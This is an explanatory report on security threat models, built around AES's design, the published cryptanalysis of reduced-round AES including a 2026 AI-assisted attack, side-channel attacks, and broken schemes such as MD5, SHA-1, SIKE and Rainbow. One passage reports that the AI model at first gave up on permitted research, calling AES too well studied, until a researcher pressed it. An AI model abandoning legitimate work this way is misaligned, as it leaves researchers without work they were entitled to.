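# Security systems whose threat models held up against skilled attackers, and whether any AI deployment resembles them

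## What it means for a threat model to hold

In computer security, a threat model is a written statement of what a defender wants to protect, what an attacker can see and do, and what the defender assumes about the system's environment. Designers use it to decide which defences to build. When a threat model fails, it is usually because an attacker did something that nobody had written down.

This happens even to the best-defended software. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, cites that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest, where one man, Manfred Paul, broke into all four major browsers (Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge). Chrome has some 3.5 billion users, and many consider Google's red team, a group of skilled people hired to test systems by attacking them, the best in the world. Böhme concludes that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws.

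Designers can sometimes anticipate what skilled attackers will do. The AES cipher, the seL4 operating-system kernel and a few devices with very small interfaces have faced such attackers for years, and the attackers either failed or succeeded only in ways the designers' guarantees did not cover. Some people argue that if the makers of a browser cannot list what attackers will do, nobody can list in advance the ways a more capable and less well understood AI system might cause harm. The exceptions do not refute this worry, but they make it possible to ask what allowed anticipation to work and whether any AI system has the same properties.

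### The basic terms, applied to a bank vault

A bank vault with an electronic combination lock might have the following threat model. The contents must stay inside. The attacker can spend a night at the door with tools and can type on the keypad. The bank assumes that the employees who know the code are honest and that the walls are as thick as the builder claimed.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data (glossary entry *attack surface*). On the vault, these are the door, the keypad, the walls, the ventilation duct and perhaps a socket through which a technician updates the lock. Removing the socket would leave the designer with one fewer point to consider.

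A specification is an exact description of how an implementation must behave. For the lock, it could be that the bolts withdraw only if the last eight digits match the stored code and the clock reads between nine and five. Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. The proof covers every possible sequence of key presses, whereas testing covers only the sequences someone thought to try.

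The proof still covers only what people wrote down. Böhme says a proof establishes that *these* properties hold within *this* model of the system under *these* assumptions. If the specification doesn't mention power cuts, a lock that springs open in a power cut can pass verification. Böhme gives a real example of a missing requirement, though not in verified software. In 2018 Google shipped Markup, an Android tool that let people crop images. It only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file, so a user who had cropped a credit card number out of a picture might still have sent the number. Researchers found this in 2023. Deleting the cropped data became a security requirement only in hindsight, though it seems obvious now.

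The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the security promise to hold. NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers hardware, firmware and software. In the vault, the base includes the lock's program, the chip that runs it, the clock and the bolts, but not the lobby lights.

A side channel is information that escapes through time, power use or shared hardware rather than through the intended output. Suppose the lock checks its eight digits in order and stops at the first wrong one. A burglar with a precise enough stopwatch can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 80 tries instead of 100 million. The lock still meets its specification, because the specification doesn't cover timing.

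### Lists of techniques and lists of powers

An enumerated threat model defends against a finite written list. Much depends on what the list contains.

If a defender lists attack techniques and builds a countermeasure for each, the attacker needs only one technique that is not on the list. Böhme describes defenders who try to stop attackers from running their own code by blocking particular system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. These defenders may forget some calls or block others that legitimate programs need, and attackers can also run code without making any system calls. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), recall a more general failure. Defenders commonly assumed that nothing malicious could run if they kept malicious code out of a program. Attackers got around this with return-oriented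 programming, which strings together fragments of the program's own legitimate code instead of injecting new code.

The alternative is to list the attacker's powers and interfaces and leave the techniques open. Rescorla and Korver (2003) did this for people who write internet standards in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. Their attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, remove, alter or forge any packet without detection. They leave open what the attacker does with the packets, but assume that the computers at either end are not compromised. They also want designers to state which threats are out of scope, since nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a later document from the IETF, the body that issues the standards, revisited the boundary Rescorla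 and Korver had drawn, which was possible because they had put it in writing.

Once the powers are fixed, a designer can offer a security definition: a precise promise that covers every attacker with those powers, whatever method the attacker uses. Such a definition, as Rogaway (2004) explains in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, has to specify what the adversary may do and when the adversary has succeeded. A common form is:

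*For every attacker A who uses only the listed powers and runs for time at most t: Pr[A succeeds] ≤ ε.*

Here Pr means probability and ε (epsilon) is a small number. Lecture slides from Purdue University call a scheme of this sort (t, ε)-secure.

The simplest attacker to analyze is one who guesses keys. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an attacker who tries q different keys finds the right one with probability q/2¹²⁸. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for a century would try roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ keys and have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of success. In an example from George Mason University teaching notes, an attacker who had performed 2⁶⁰ operations every second since the big bang against a (2¹²⁰, 2⁻⁴⁰)-secure scheme would have gained an advantage of less than one in a trillion.

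Guessing is only one technique, however, and the formula covers all of them. It is fair to ask how anyone could support a claim about methods that nobody has yet thought of. Cryptographers do it by reduction: they show that any successful attacker on a large construction, whatever that attacker does internally, could serve as a component in an attack on something smaller inside it. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, works through an example that he proved with Mihir Bellare and Joe Kilian. It concerns the CBC-MAC, a way of using a cipher to compute a short tag by which the recipient of a message can check who sent it. If an attacker sees tags for q messages, each m blocks long, and the cipher works on blocks of n bits, then

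*chance of forging a tag ≤ insecurity of the cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ.*

For AES, n is 128. With a billion messages of one kilobyte each, the added term is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. The result holds only if all the messages have the same length, a condition stated in the theorem.

That leaves the insecurity of the cipher itself. A cipher is a primitive, a basic cryptographic building block, and no proof reduces the security of AES to that of something simpler. Confidence in AES comes from capable people having tried and failed to break it, and from its security margin, the distance between the strongest known attack and the full system. The promise about every possible attacker therefore depends on the record of failed attempts to break the cipher.

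The definition of success also matters, and cryptographers make it easy for the attacker. In Rogaway's account of block ciphers, the attacker submits any input blocks it likes and receives either the cipher's outputs or those of a randomly chosen permutation. It then has to tell which it was given. Its advantage is

*Pr[A answers "cipher" when it is the cipher] − Pr[A answers "cipher" when it is random].*

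An attacker with a noticeable advantage counts as having broken the cipher, even without learning any of the key. Rogaway concedes that this gives the adversary unrealistic power, but argues that for low-level components a simple, pessimistic definition is better than a realistic one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that if defenders underestimate what attackers can do, the first successful attack will reveal the mistake, but no observation will ever reveal an overestimate. Pessimism can therefore waste effort indefinitely, though it is still the better error when a security promise has to hold.

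Definitions of this kind are fairly new. Rogaway writes that before Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced them in 1982, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks, and a scheme earned trust only when clever people failed to break it. That approach persisted in some places. Rogaway recalls reading an explanation of Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, written as a play. A developer called Athena proposes a design, a friendly adversary called Euripides breaks it, and Athena revises it until Euripides has no more complaints and the protocol is finished. Neither of them defines what the protocol is supposed to achieve.

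### How a system can be defeated

An attacker can get the contents of the vault in quite different ways, and the method affects how we should judge the threat model.

If the lock opens for a wrong code, the attacker has achieved a break inside the model, which means defeating the promise using only the listed powers. If one of the trusted employees sells the code, the lock has worked as designed, but the bank was wrong about its staff. This is an assumption failure, because something the threat model took for granted is false. An out-of-scope attack targets something the threat model never promised to protect. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS* gives the example of someone who keeps papers in an unbreakable safe, while a spy with a hidden camera reads them whenever the owner takes them out.

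For each system, we therefore need to establish what its designers promised, who attacked it, how hard they tried, and which of these places the successful attacks hit.

Whether an attack broke a threat model's assumptions or fell outside its scope can be disputed. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. One variant of it had a security proof, but researchers still recovered protected text by sending the receiving computer small pieces of encrypted data and watching how it reacted to errors. The proof's model had left out the different ways real software reports a failure, and the researchers described their attack as outside the security model. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two critics of the field whom Herley and van Oorschot also quote, compared it with a later attack on TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and complained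 of a clever variant on the type of attack that a proof was supposed to exclude. In this report's terms it was an assumption failure, because the proof depended on error handling giving nothing away, though a defender might prefer to call it out of scope.

### Whether "held up" can be refuted

That preference is the main reason to doubt the whole exercise. If defenders may declare every successful attack out of scope, the claim that no attack inside the model has succeeded is empty, because no attack could refute it. Herley and van Oorschot compare this to the familiar claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. A Scotsman who takes sugar can't refute that claim, because nobody has settled who counts as a true one.

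Herley makes a narrower argument, which is that claims that a measure is *necessary* for security are unfalsifiable. Refuting such a claim would take a system known to be secure without the measure. People can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but they cannot observe that it is secure, because it may still fail later. A claim that certain goals are *sufficient* can be refuted by one system that meets them all and comes to harm anyway. Herley and van Oorschot add that a claim of the form "X should never happen under assumptions A, B and C" can also be refuted, by making X happen while A, B and C hold.

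A system therefore counts here as having held up only if its designers wrote the promise down before the attack and the promise is valuable to the system's users.

Requiring a threat model to be written in advance stops defenders from changing what it covers after they have seen an attack. This requirement alone is too easy to satisfy, because a designer can always promise very little. A bank that promised only that its vault door was forty centimetres thick could be robbed repeatedly without breaking that promise. Herley and van Oorschot use the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit one to show how little a true statement can mean. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is a tautology, and the extra length doesn't protect against an attacker who steals keys instead of guessing them.

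Usefulness is a matter of judgement, but there are some signs to go by. Rogaway measures a definition by how many people and papers use it. Herley argues that when defenders respond to an out-of-scope attack by adding it to their goals, they are admitting that the original goals were not what they really cared about. Out-of-scope attacks do not refute a promise, but a long run of them against the same system is evidence that the promise was too narrow.

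Assumptions need similar treatment. Philosophers of science have pointed out that a failed prediction rarely shows which premise was wrong, so a defender can usually find an assumption to blame. Herley and van Oorschot still see value in a formal guarantee because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", leaving investigators a short list to check. They cite the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. It depends on few and well-understood assumptions, so after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it, researchers could work out where the weakness in the implementations probably lay. But a promise is not worth much to ordinary users if it depends on an assumption they cannot satisfy, however early its author wrote it down.

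Even a system that passes has only held up so far, against the people who have tried to break it. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. Herley and van Oorschot borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Herley mentions that he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. He draws no conclusion about the password's strength, and there is no sign that anyone ever tried to guess it.

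## AES: twenty-five years of public attack

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has had attackers continuously since its designers published it in 1998, whereas Herley's password may never have had one. AES is a block cipher that uses a secret key to turn each block of 16 bytes into 16 scrambled bytes, which anyone with the key can unscramble. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026) calls it probably the most widespread cipher. It protects web traffic, phones, disks and Wi-Fi, so cryptographers have good reason to look for a flaw.

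### The promise and the competition

For any fixed key, AES is a permutation of the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, meaning that each input has one output and no two inputs share an output. It is meant to meet the standard in Rogaway's account of block ciphers, which is that nobody without the key can tell this permutation from a random one, even on inputs they choose. In its 1997 call for candidates, NIST said it would judge their security partly by how far their output was indistinguishable from a random permutation. Since anyone can try every key, cryptographers count a method as an attack only if it does better than trying every key.

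The cipher's designers, the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, set a broader goal in their submission. They wanted no attack to work better on their cipher than on most possible ciphers of the same size. This goal expressly covered attackers who know or choose relations between several secret keys, but later attacks showed that the cipher did not meet it.

NIST wanted a replacement for DES, the 1977 American encryption standard, whose 56-bit keys had become short enough to find by trying every possibility. Entrants had to publish their designs in full. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998, and NIST invited everyone, including rival teams, to attack them. It named five finalists in 1999, chose Daemen and Rijmen's cipher (then called Rijndael) in October 2000, and made it a standard in November 2001. Rijndael ran fast on everything from smart cards to servers, but it did not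 win on its security margin. NIST's final report rated that margin adequate, and rated the margin of Serpent, a slower finalist with 32 rounds, high.

### How the cipher works, and why its designers trusted it

AES arranges the 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid and starts by combining them with key material using XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same value twice restores the original. The cipher then repeats a round of four steps:

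1. Byte substitution replaces each byte with another, using a fixed table of 256 entries known as the S-box.
2. Row shifting rotates the four rows of the grid by zero, one, two and three places.
3. Column mixing replaces each byte in a column with a combination of all four bytes in that column.
4. Key addition XORs the grid with a 16-byte round key, which AES derives from the main key.

AES uses 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for 192 bits and 14 for 256 bits, and the last round omits the column mixing. If two inputs differ in one byte, their grids differ in four bytes after one round and normally in all sixteen after two. The S-box is the only nonlinear step, and without it an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations.

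Daemen and Rijmen designed the rounds against the two strongest techniques then known. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for a difference in the outputs that turns up too often. The AES S-box turns a given input difference into a given output difference for at most 4 of its 256 inputs, a probability of 2⁻⁶. Column mixing also forces differences to spread: if any byte of a column differs, then at least five of the eight bytes before and after mixing do. From this the designers proved that any chain of differences across four rounds passes through at least 25 S-boxes. The probability of such a chain is therefore at most

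*(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰.*

Only about 2¹²⁷ pairs of blocks have any particular difference, so an attacker who tried them all would not expect to find one that follows the chain. Linear cryptanalysis looks for linear equations between input, output and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time. The same 25 S-boxes imply that an attacker using a single chain of these equations would need around 2¹⁵⁰ blocks, which is more than exist.

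This is a good argument about two techniques, but it assumes the rounds behave independently. It also bounds only single chains, and several chains can add up. More importantly, it doesn't cover techniques that nobody had thought of in 1998. The designers guarded against those by adding rounds. They knew of no attack on more than six rounds that was faster than trying every key, and they explained in their submission that they had added four more as a security margin.

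### Attacks on every round

In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich showed that AES-256 and AES-192 were weaker than their key lengths imply against an attacker who sees encryptions under four unknown keys and controls how those keys differ. Such an attacker could recover a 256-bit key in about 2^99.5 steps, while trying every key would take 2^256. For AES-192 the attack needed 2^176 steps. The weakness is in the key schedule, the procedure that expands the main key into round keys. In these longer versions it mixes the key so slowly that an attacker can choose differences between keys that cancel differences in the data, round after round. With Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir, they then attacked nine of the 14 rounds of AES-256 in 2^39 steps, which an ordinary computer can do.

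Defenders of AES reply that a properly built system chooses its keys independently at random, so no attacker gets related ones. The related-key attacks were outside the scope of NIST's criterion, which concerns a single secret key, but they counted as breaks under the broader goal in Daemen and Rijmen's submission. Only the NIST criterion has held up, though NIST had written it down twelve years before the attacks, and it covers what most users need. Designers who build something else out of AES, such as a hash function in which an attacker can influence the keys, cannot rely on it.

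The second attack on the full cipher needs only one key. Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published it in 2011 and named it the biclique attack. It still considers every possible key, but it sorts the keys into groups that share much of the computation, so testing a group takes less work than testing its keys separately. Jean, Derbez and Fouque (2012), in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, report that it takes 2¹²⁶·² encryptions and 2⁸⁸ chosen inputs against AES-128. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would take about 3.5 times as many encryptions.

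If the promise is that no attack is faster than trying every key, this attack counts as a break within the threat model. In *(t, ε)* terms, it lowers the *t* that AES-128 can claim by about two bits. A machine making 10¹⁸ trials a second would still need 8.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds to make 2¹²⁶ trials, or about 2.7 trillion years, nearly 200 times the age of the universe.

### Seven rounds

Cryptographers learn more from attacking shortened versions of AES than from attacking the full cipher, because they can see which techniques make progress and how far they get. By 2000, before AES became a standard, attacks had reached seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, using nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Attacks still reach only seven rounds, but they now need far fewer resources, according to figures from Jean and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and, for 2026, Nasr and Carlini in *Cryptanalysis of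 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*.

| Year of attack | Work, in encryptions | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | just under 2¹²⁸ | just under 2¹²⁸ |
| 2008 | 2¹¹⁷·² | 2¹¹²·² |
| 2010 | 2¹¹⁰·² | 2¹⁰⁶·² |
| 2012 | 2⁹⁹ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 2026 | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ | 2¹⁰⁵ |

The last two rows are meet-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker computes forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs and looks for a match in the middle. This family of attacks began with an observation about four rounds of AES. Suppose an attacker encrypts 256 blocks that are identical except in one byte, which takes every value from 0 to 255, and records one byte of each result. Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008 that 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list of 256 recorded bytes, so four rounds can produce at most 2²⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible lists. The attacker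 can, in principle, compute a table of those lists beforehand.

A seven-round attack adds one round before those four and two after them. To compute the list across the added rounds, the attacker guesses nine bytes of key material: four at the start, four in the last round and one in the round before that. The attacker then looks up the list in the table. A wrong guess almost always gives a list that isn't there.

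A table of 2²⁰⁰ entries is useless against a 128-bit key, because trying every key takes far less work. In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir shrank the table to 2¹²⁷ entries by waiting for a rare pair of inputs whose differences follow a particular pattern through the cipher. Such a pair leaves far fewer lists possible. They also ignored the order of the bytes in each list, so they did not have to guess another key byte that affected only the order. Jean and colleagues reduced the table to 2⁸⁸ entries and used the rare pair to narrow the eight outer key bytes to about 2¹⁶ combinations. The pair did not narrow the ninth byte, so they tried all 256 values.

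Their total follows from these numbers. The 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs contain about 2⁷² pairs that might be the rare one. Each pair requires 2¹⁶ × 2⁸ = 2²⁴ guesses, or 2⁹⁶ in all. Testing one guess takes as much work as eight (2³) encryptions, so the whole attack takes as much work as 2⁹⁹ encryptions.

### How the July 2026 attack removes the ninth guess

Nasr and Carlini work at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to do without the ninth byte. That byte lies next to an S-box. The table describes values on one side of the S-box. The attacker can compute the values on the other side, except that the unknown key byte has been XORed into each one.

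The AES S-box has a simple formula. There is a form of arithmetic in which the 256 byte values can be added (by XOR, written ⊕), multiplied and divided. In that arithmetic the S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte, applies a fixed linear scrambling *L*, and adds the constant 99:

*S(x) = L(1/x) ⊕ 99.*

Daemen and Rijmen chose reciprocals because they resist differential cryptanalysis well, and because a short formula reassures people that the designers hid no trapdoor in the table. The new attack uses the formula in three steps:

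1. The attacker picks one of the 256 computed values as a reference and XORs it with each of the others. The key byte is in both values, so it cancels, and so does the 99.
2. The attacker undoes *L*, which is public. What remains is 1/a ⊕ 1/b, where a and b are the corresponding values on the table's side of the S-box.
3. The attacker takes the reciprocal of that. If *s* stands for the reference value a, and *d* for the difference a ⊕ b, the result is *g = s²/d ⊕ s*.

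The attacker can compute every *g*, and whoever builds the table can compute every *d*. One unknown byte, *s*, connects them by multiplying every 1/*d* by the same factor and then shifting every result by the same amount.

Adding two of the *g* values removes the shift, and dividing one such sum by another removes the multiplication. The resulting ratio is the same whether the attacker computes it from *g* or from 1/d, so it can be used as a fingerprint for looking up the table without knowing *s* or the key byte. Nasr and Carlini call this the Möbius bridge, after the type of formula that links *g* and *d*. Astronomers can similarly match two photographs of the same stars by comparing ratios of distances, which stay the same if the camera has zoomed and moved between them.

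The two sides' ratios are still hard to match, because each ratio depends on which four values went into it and the two sides hold their values in different orders. Comparing every possible ratio would take about 2²⁹ operations for each lookup. The model solved this by raising the sum of each pair of values to a power, adding the results over all pairs, and taking ratios of those totals, which are the same in any order. Computing the totals directly would bring the whole attack to 2⁹⁹·⁷ encryptions, slightly more than the old attack. Precomputed tables reduced the work for each guess to about 1,690 table lookups, compared with 1,280 in the 2012 attack.

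With the ninth byte gone there are 2⁸⁸ guesses. Nasr and Carlini count 160 lookups as one encryption (ten rounds of 16 bytes), which gives

*2⁸⁸ × 1,690 / 160 ≈ 2⁹¹·⁴.*

A second kind of fingerprint and a more efficient order of computation lower this to 2⁸⁹·³, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how one counts. The trick works only once, because every other byte the attacker has to guess reaches the table through column mixing, which blends four bytes and destroys the simple relation between the two sides.

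Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model gave up in early runs on the ground that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it several times to aim for a publishable result, and three days later it had the main idea. The project cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The same model also halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, so it was a capable attacker. It made a seven-round attack on AES much more efficient but did not reach an eighth round.

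### Checking an attack that nobody can run

No one can carry out 2⁸⁹ encryptions, so Nasr and Carlini tested the attack in parts. They proved that the right key produces a matching fingerprint, apart from rare exceptions that the attack allows for. To check whether wrong keys also match, they took one random key, tried all 2³² values of four of its bytes in the last round, and found that only the correct value matched.

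They also ran the entire attack on a miniature AES with seven rounds and a 24-bit key. It recovered all 50 random keys they tried, with 64 times fewer table lookups than the 2012 method. They recovered another 50 out of 50 on real seven-round AES, but with two shortcuts: they built only the table entry that ought to match, and they used their knowledge of the key to pick out the rare pair of inputs. The second shortcut leaves little untested, because it skips a stage that the new attack inherits unchanged from the old one. But because of the first, nobody has searched a full table for real seven-round AES to check for false matches. The evidence that these are rare is statistical, along with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that random data almost never matches a full-length fingerprint. However, the attack stores shortened fingerprints, and the proof assumes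 that wrong guesses behave like random data.

The two researchers, who are not specialists in ciphers, needed nearly a month to convince themselves. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which uses the same property of reciprocals to save time and memory in the same 2012 attack. They submitted their paper a day after Anthropic's announcement, which suggests they reached the idea separately. They write that mathematicians knew the property well but that its usefulness for this kind of attack had "surprisingly remained unexamined".

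### The security margin in numbers

According to Sun and colleagues, the best single-key attacks that do substantially better than trying every key reach 7 of 10 rounds for AES-128, 9 of 12 for AES-192 and 9 of 14 for AES-256. That leaves margins of three, three and five rounds.

Even the seven-round attack is far out of reach, mostly because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of data. At 16 bytes each, they come to about 6.5 × 10³² bytes, enough to fill some 32 billion billion 20-terabyte disks. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough of the result, estimates that streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. The key's owner would have to encrypt all of it under that one key. Rogaway's bound for the CBC-MAC shows why no careful owner would do so. Its guarantee runs out at around 2⁶⁴ blocks, however good the cipher is, and the attack needs two trillion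 times as many. Nasr and Carlini also describe a variant that needs only 2⁹⁶·¹ chosen inputs, but it requires 2⁹⁶·³ encryptions and a similar amount of memory.

Attacks that assume a weaker attacker also improved in 2026. When the attacker sees random inputs but cannot choose them, the best previous attack reached six rounds of AES-128. Sun and colleagues reached seven, using 2¹¹⁶·⁵ inputs. *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES* (Kara and Balıkçı, 2026) describes how to recover keys from six rounds using only the encrypted output, provided the input is English text in the usual computer encoding. *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES* (Yan, Tan and Qi, 2026) gives the first method for telling seven rounds from a random permutation without using every possible input.

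All this work reduces the capabilities or effort an attacker needs, but none of it breaks an additional round of AES-128. That is reassuring, but a margin of three rounds is hard to interpret because a new technique could break several rounds at once. The margin has shrunk slowly since 2000, which makes such a jump look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Where attackers got the keys

People who wanted actual keys left the mathematics alone and attacked the computers that ran it.

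Programmers used to speed up AES by merging substitution and column mixing into large lookup tables. A processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast cache, so a lookup finishes sooner if the program has recently read from the same part of the table. In the first round, the position looked up is an input byte XORed with a key byte, so anyone who knows the input and can tell which positions were fast learns something about the key. In *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (2005), Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete key over a network from a server that used a standard encryption library. He needed more than 200 million timed encryptions, and he had set up the server to report its own timings. His result refuted the statement in NIST's final report on the AES competition that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks.

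Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer needed less help from their target. In *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (2006), they ran an ordinary program on the same Linux machine as a disk-encryption system. The program filled the cache with its own data, triggered an encryption, and checked which of its data the encryption had pushed out. They recovered the key from 800 encryptions, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis.

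A chip's power draw also varies slightly with the bits it handles. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published a way to exploit this in 1999, while the AES competition was still running. The attacker guesses one key byte, predicts a bit of the S-box output for each of many recorded encryptions, and sorts the power recordings into two groups by the predicted bit. If the guess is right, the groups' averages differ. With 256 possible values per byte, a 16-byte key takes at most 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Eyal Ronen, Shamir and two colleagues used power analysis to extract the AES key that Philips Hue bulbs used to check software updates. All bulbs of a given type had the same key, so the researchers could install their own software on other people's bulbs.

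These failures came from a false assumption. The definition of a secure cipher gives the attacker access to inputs and outputs, and assumes that the machine running the cipher reveals nothing else.

Other systems failed because they misused the cipher. AES handles 16 bytes at a time, and a mode of operation is a rule for applying it to longer messages. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so equal blocks produce equal outputs and an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found Zoom using it for video meetings in 2020. The weakness was in the mode rather than in AES, since any permutation sends equal inputs to equal outputs. GCM is a much better mode, but its security proof assumes a fresh number for every message. If a system repeats one, an eavesdropper can learn the XOR of two messages and may be able to forge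 new ones. Hanno Böck and colleagues scanned the web in 2016 and found 184 servers that repeated these numbers.

Engineers have developed defenses against most of these attacks. To counter timing attacks, they write constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of operations nor the memory addresses depend on secrets. Intel began building AES instructions into its processors in 2010, and other manufacturers followed. These instructions perform a round without using tables in memory. They are also faster than software tables, taking 5.63 processor cycles per encryption on Nasr and Carlini's machine instead of 195.7. To make power analysis harder, though not impossible, designers split each secret value into random pieces and process the pieces separately. Authenticated modes such as GCM let the recipient detect any change to a message, and the 2018 version of TLS allows only these modes.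 If a system mistakenly repeats a number that should be used only once, a later variant of GCM, AES-GCM-SIV, lets an eavesdropper learn only whether two messages were identical.

### A record without a theorem

None of these repairs required a change to the cipher. That is a strong record, but nobody can prove mathematically that such an algorithm is absolutely secure, as Jian Guo, one of Bao's co-authors, says in NTU's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom*. The designers came nearest to a proof with their count of 25 S-boxes. By Mayo's standard the test has been severe. The design has always been public, a successful attack would make a career, and the attackers have included the designers' competitors, several generations of academics and now an AI model that has weakened other schemes.

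However, the public record includes only attacks that people have published. IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 but kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency, and academics did not publish the technique until around 1990. In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified documents, up to top secret with the longer keys. It is unlikely to have done so if its own experts knew of a practical attack, unless they were sure nobody else would find it. But that decision is more than twenty years old. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and were withholding their methods. Unpublished attacks on important systems therefore exist, and outsiders cannot rule out that someone has one on AES.

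## Ciphers and signature schemes that fell

AES may have survived by luck. Cryptographers have proposed hundreds of schemes, and if each had some chance of lasting regardless of its merits, a few would still be unbroken, and people would cite those few. Many other schemes had equally exact security claims, but attackers broke them using only the capabilities that the definitions allowed, without measuring timing or power consumption.

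### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, 128 bits long for MD5 (1992) and 160 for SHA-1 (1995). People sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message, so nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist because there are more messages than fingerprints, so a hash function is only meant to make them hard to find. Someone who hashes random messages can expect a collision after about 2⁶⁴ tries for MD5 and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, and any method that is much faster counts as a break.

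In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented MD5 collisions that had taken about an hour to find on a large IBM server. Attackers later used an MD5 collision to make the Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, look like software signed by Microsoft.

SHA-1 fell more slowly. Wang and two co-authors described an attack in 2005 that needed 2⁶⁹ hash computations, which nobody tried to run at the time. Marc Stevens and colleagues in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first collision in 2017, using about 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-card time. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin spent about $75,000 on rented graphics cards to produce a collision between two files that began with different text the researchers had chosen, which is much more useful to a forger.

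### SIKE and Rainbow

Public-key cryptography uses a key that anyone may know to encrypt messages or check signatures, and a key that only the owner knows to decrypt or sign. A large quantum computer could break the public-key schemes in common use, so NIST opened a contest for replacements in 2016. Researchers broke two of the strongest-looking entries in 2022.

SIKE used elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Each party's secret was a route from one curve to another. Each also had to publish where its route sent certain points, because the other party needed this to complete the exchange. Weeks after NIST promoted SIKE to the fourth round of its contest, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that these extra points revealed the route. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) records that their program broke a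 version meant to match the security of AES-128 in about ten minutes on a single processor core. A later program broke a much larger version in 11 seconds. PostQuantum.com's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that finding a route without the extra points may still be hard.

Rainbow was a signature scheme and a finalist in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition. Its public key was a system of quadratic equations, and a signature was a solution to that system. The signer could find one because they knew the system's hidden layers. Ward Beullens found a way to recover the secret key from the public key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop.

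### How often candidates fail

Bernstein, whose timing attack on AES appeared in the previous section, also counted the failures among all 69 submissions that NIST posted as complete in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown by November 2023 that breaking its smallest proposed version took less work than trying every AES-128 key. NIST had set that amount of work as the minimum and estimated it at 2¹⁴³ gates, or elementary operations on bits. Bernstein ignored software bugs and counted a scheme as unbroken if the published estimates left room for doubt.

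| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

These breaks vary widely in severity. EMBLEM missed the minimum by a factor of about 128, which would make no difference to any user today. But 20 of the 33 were broken by attacks that somebody had run or could easily have run.

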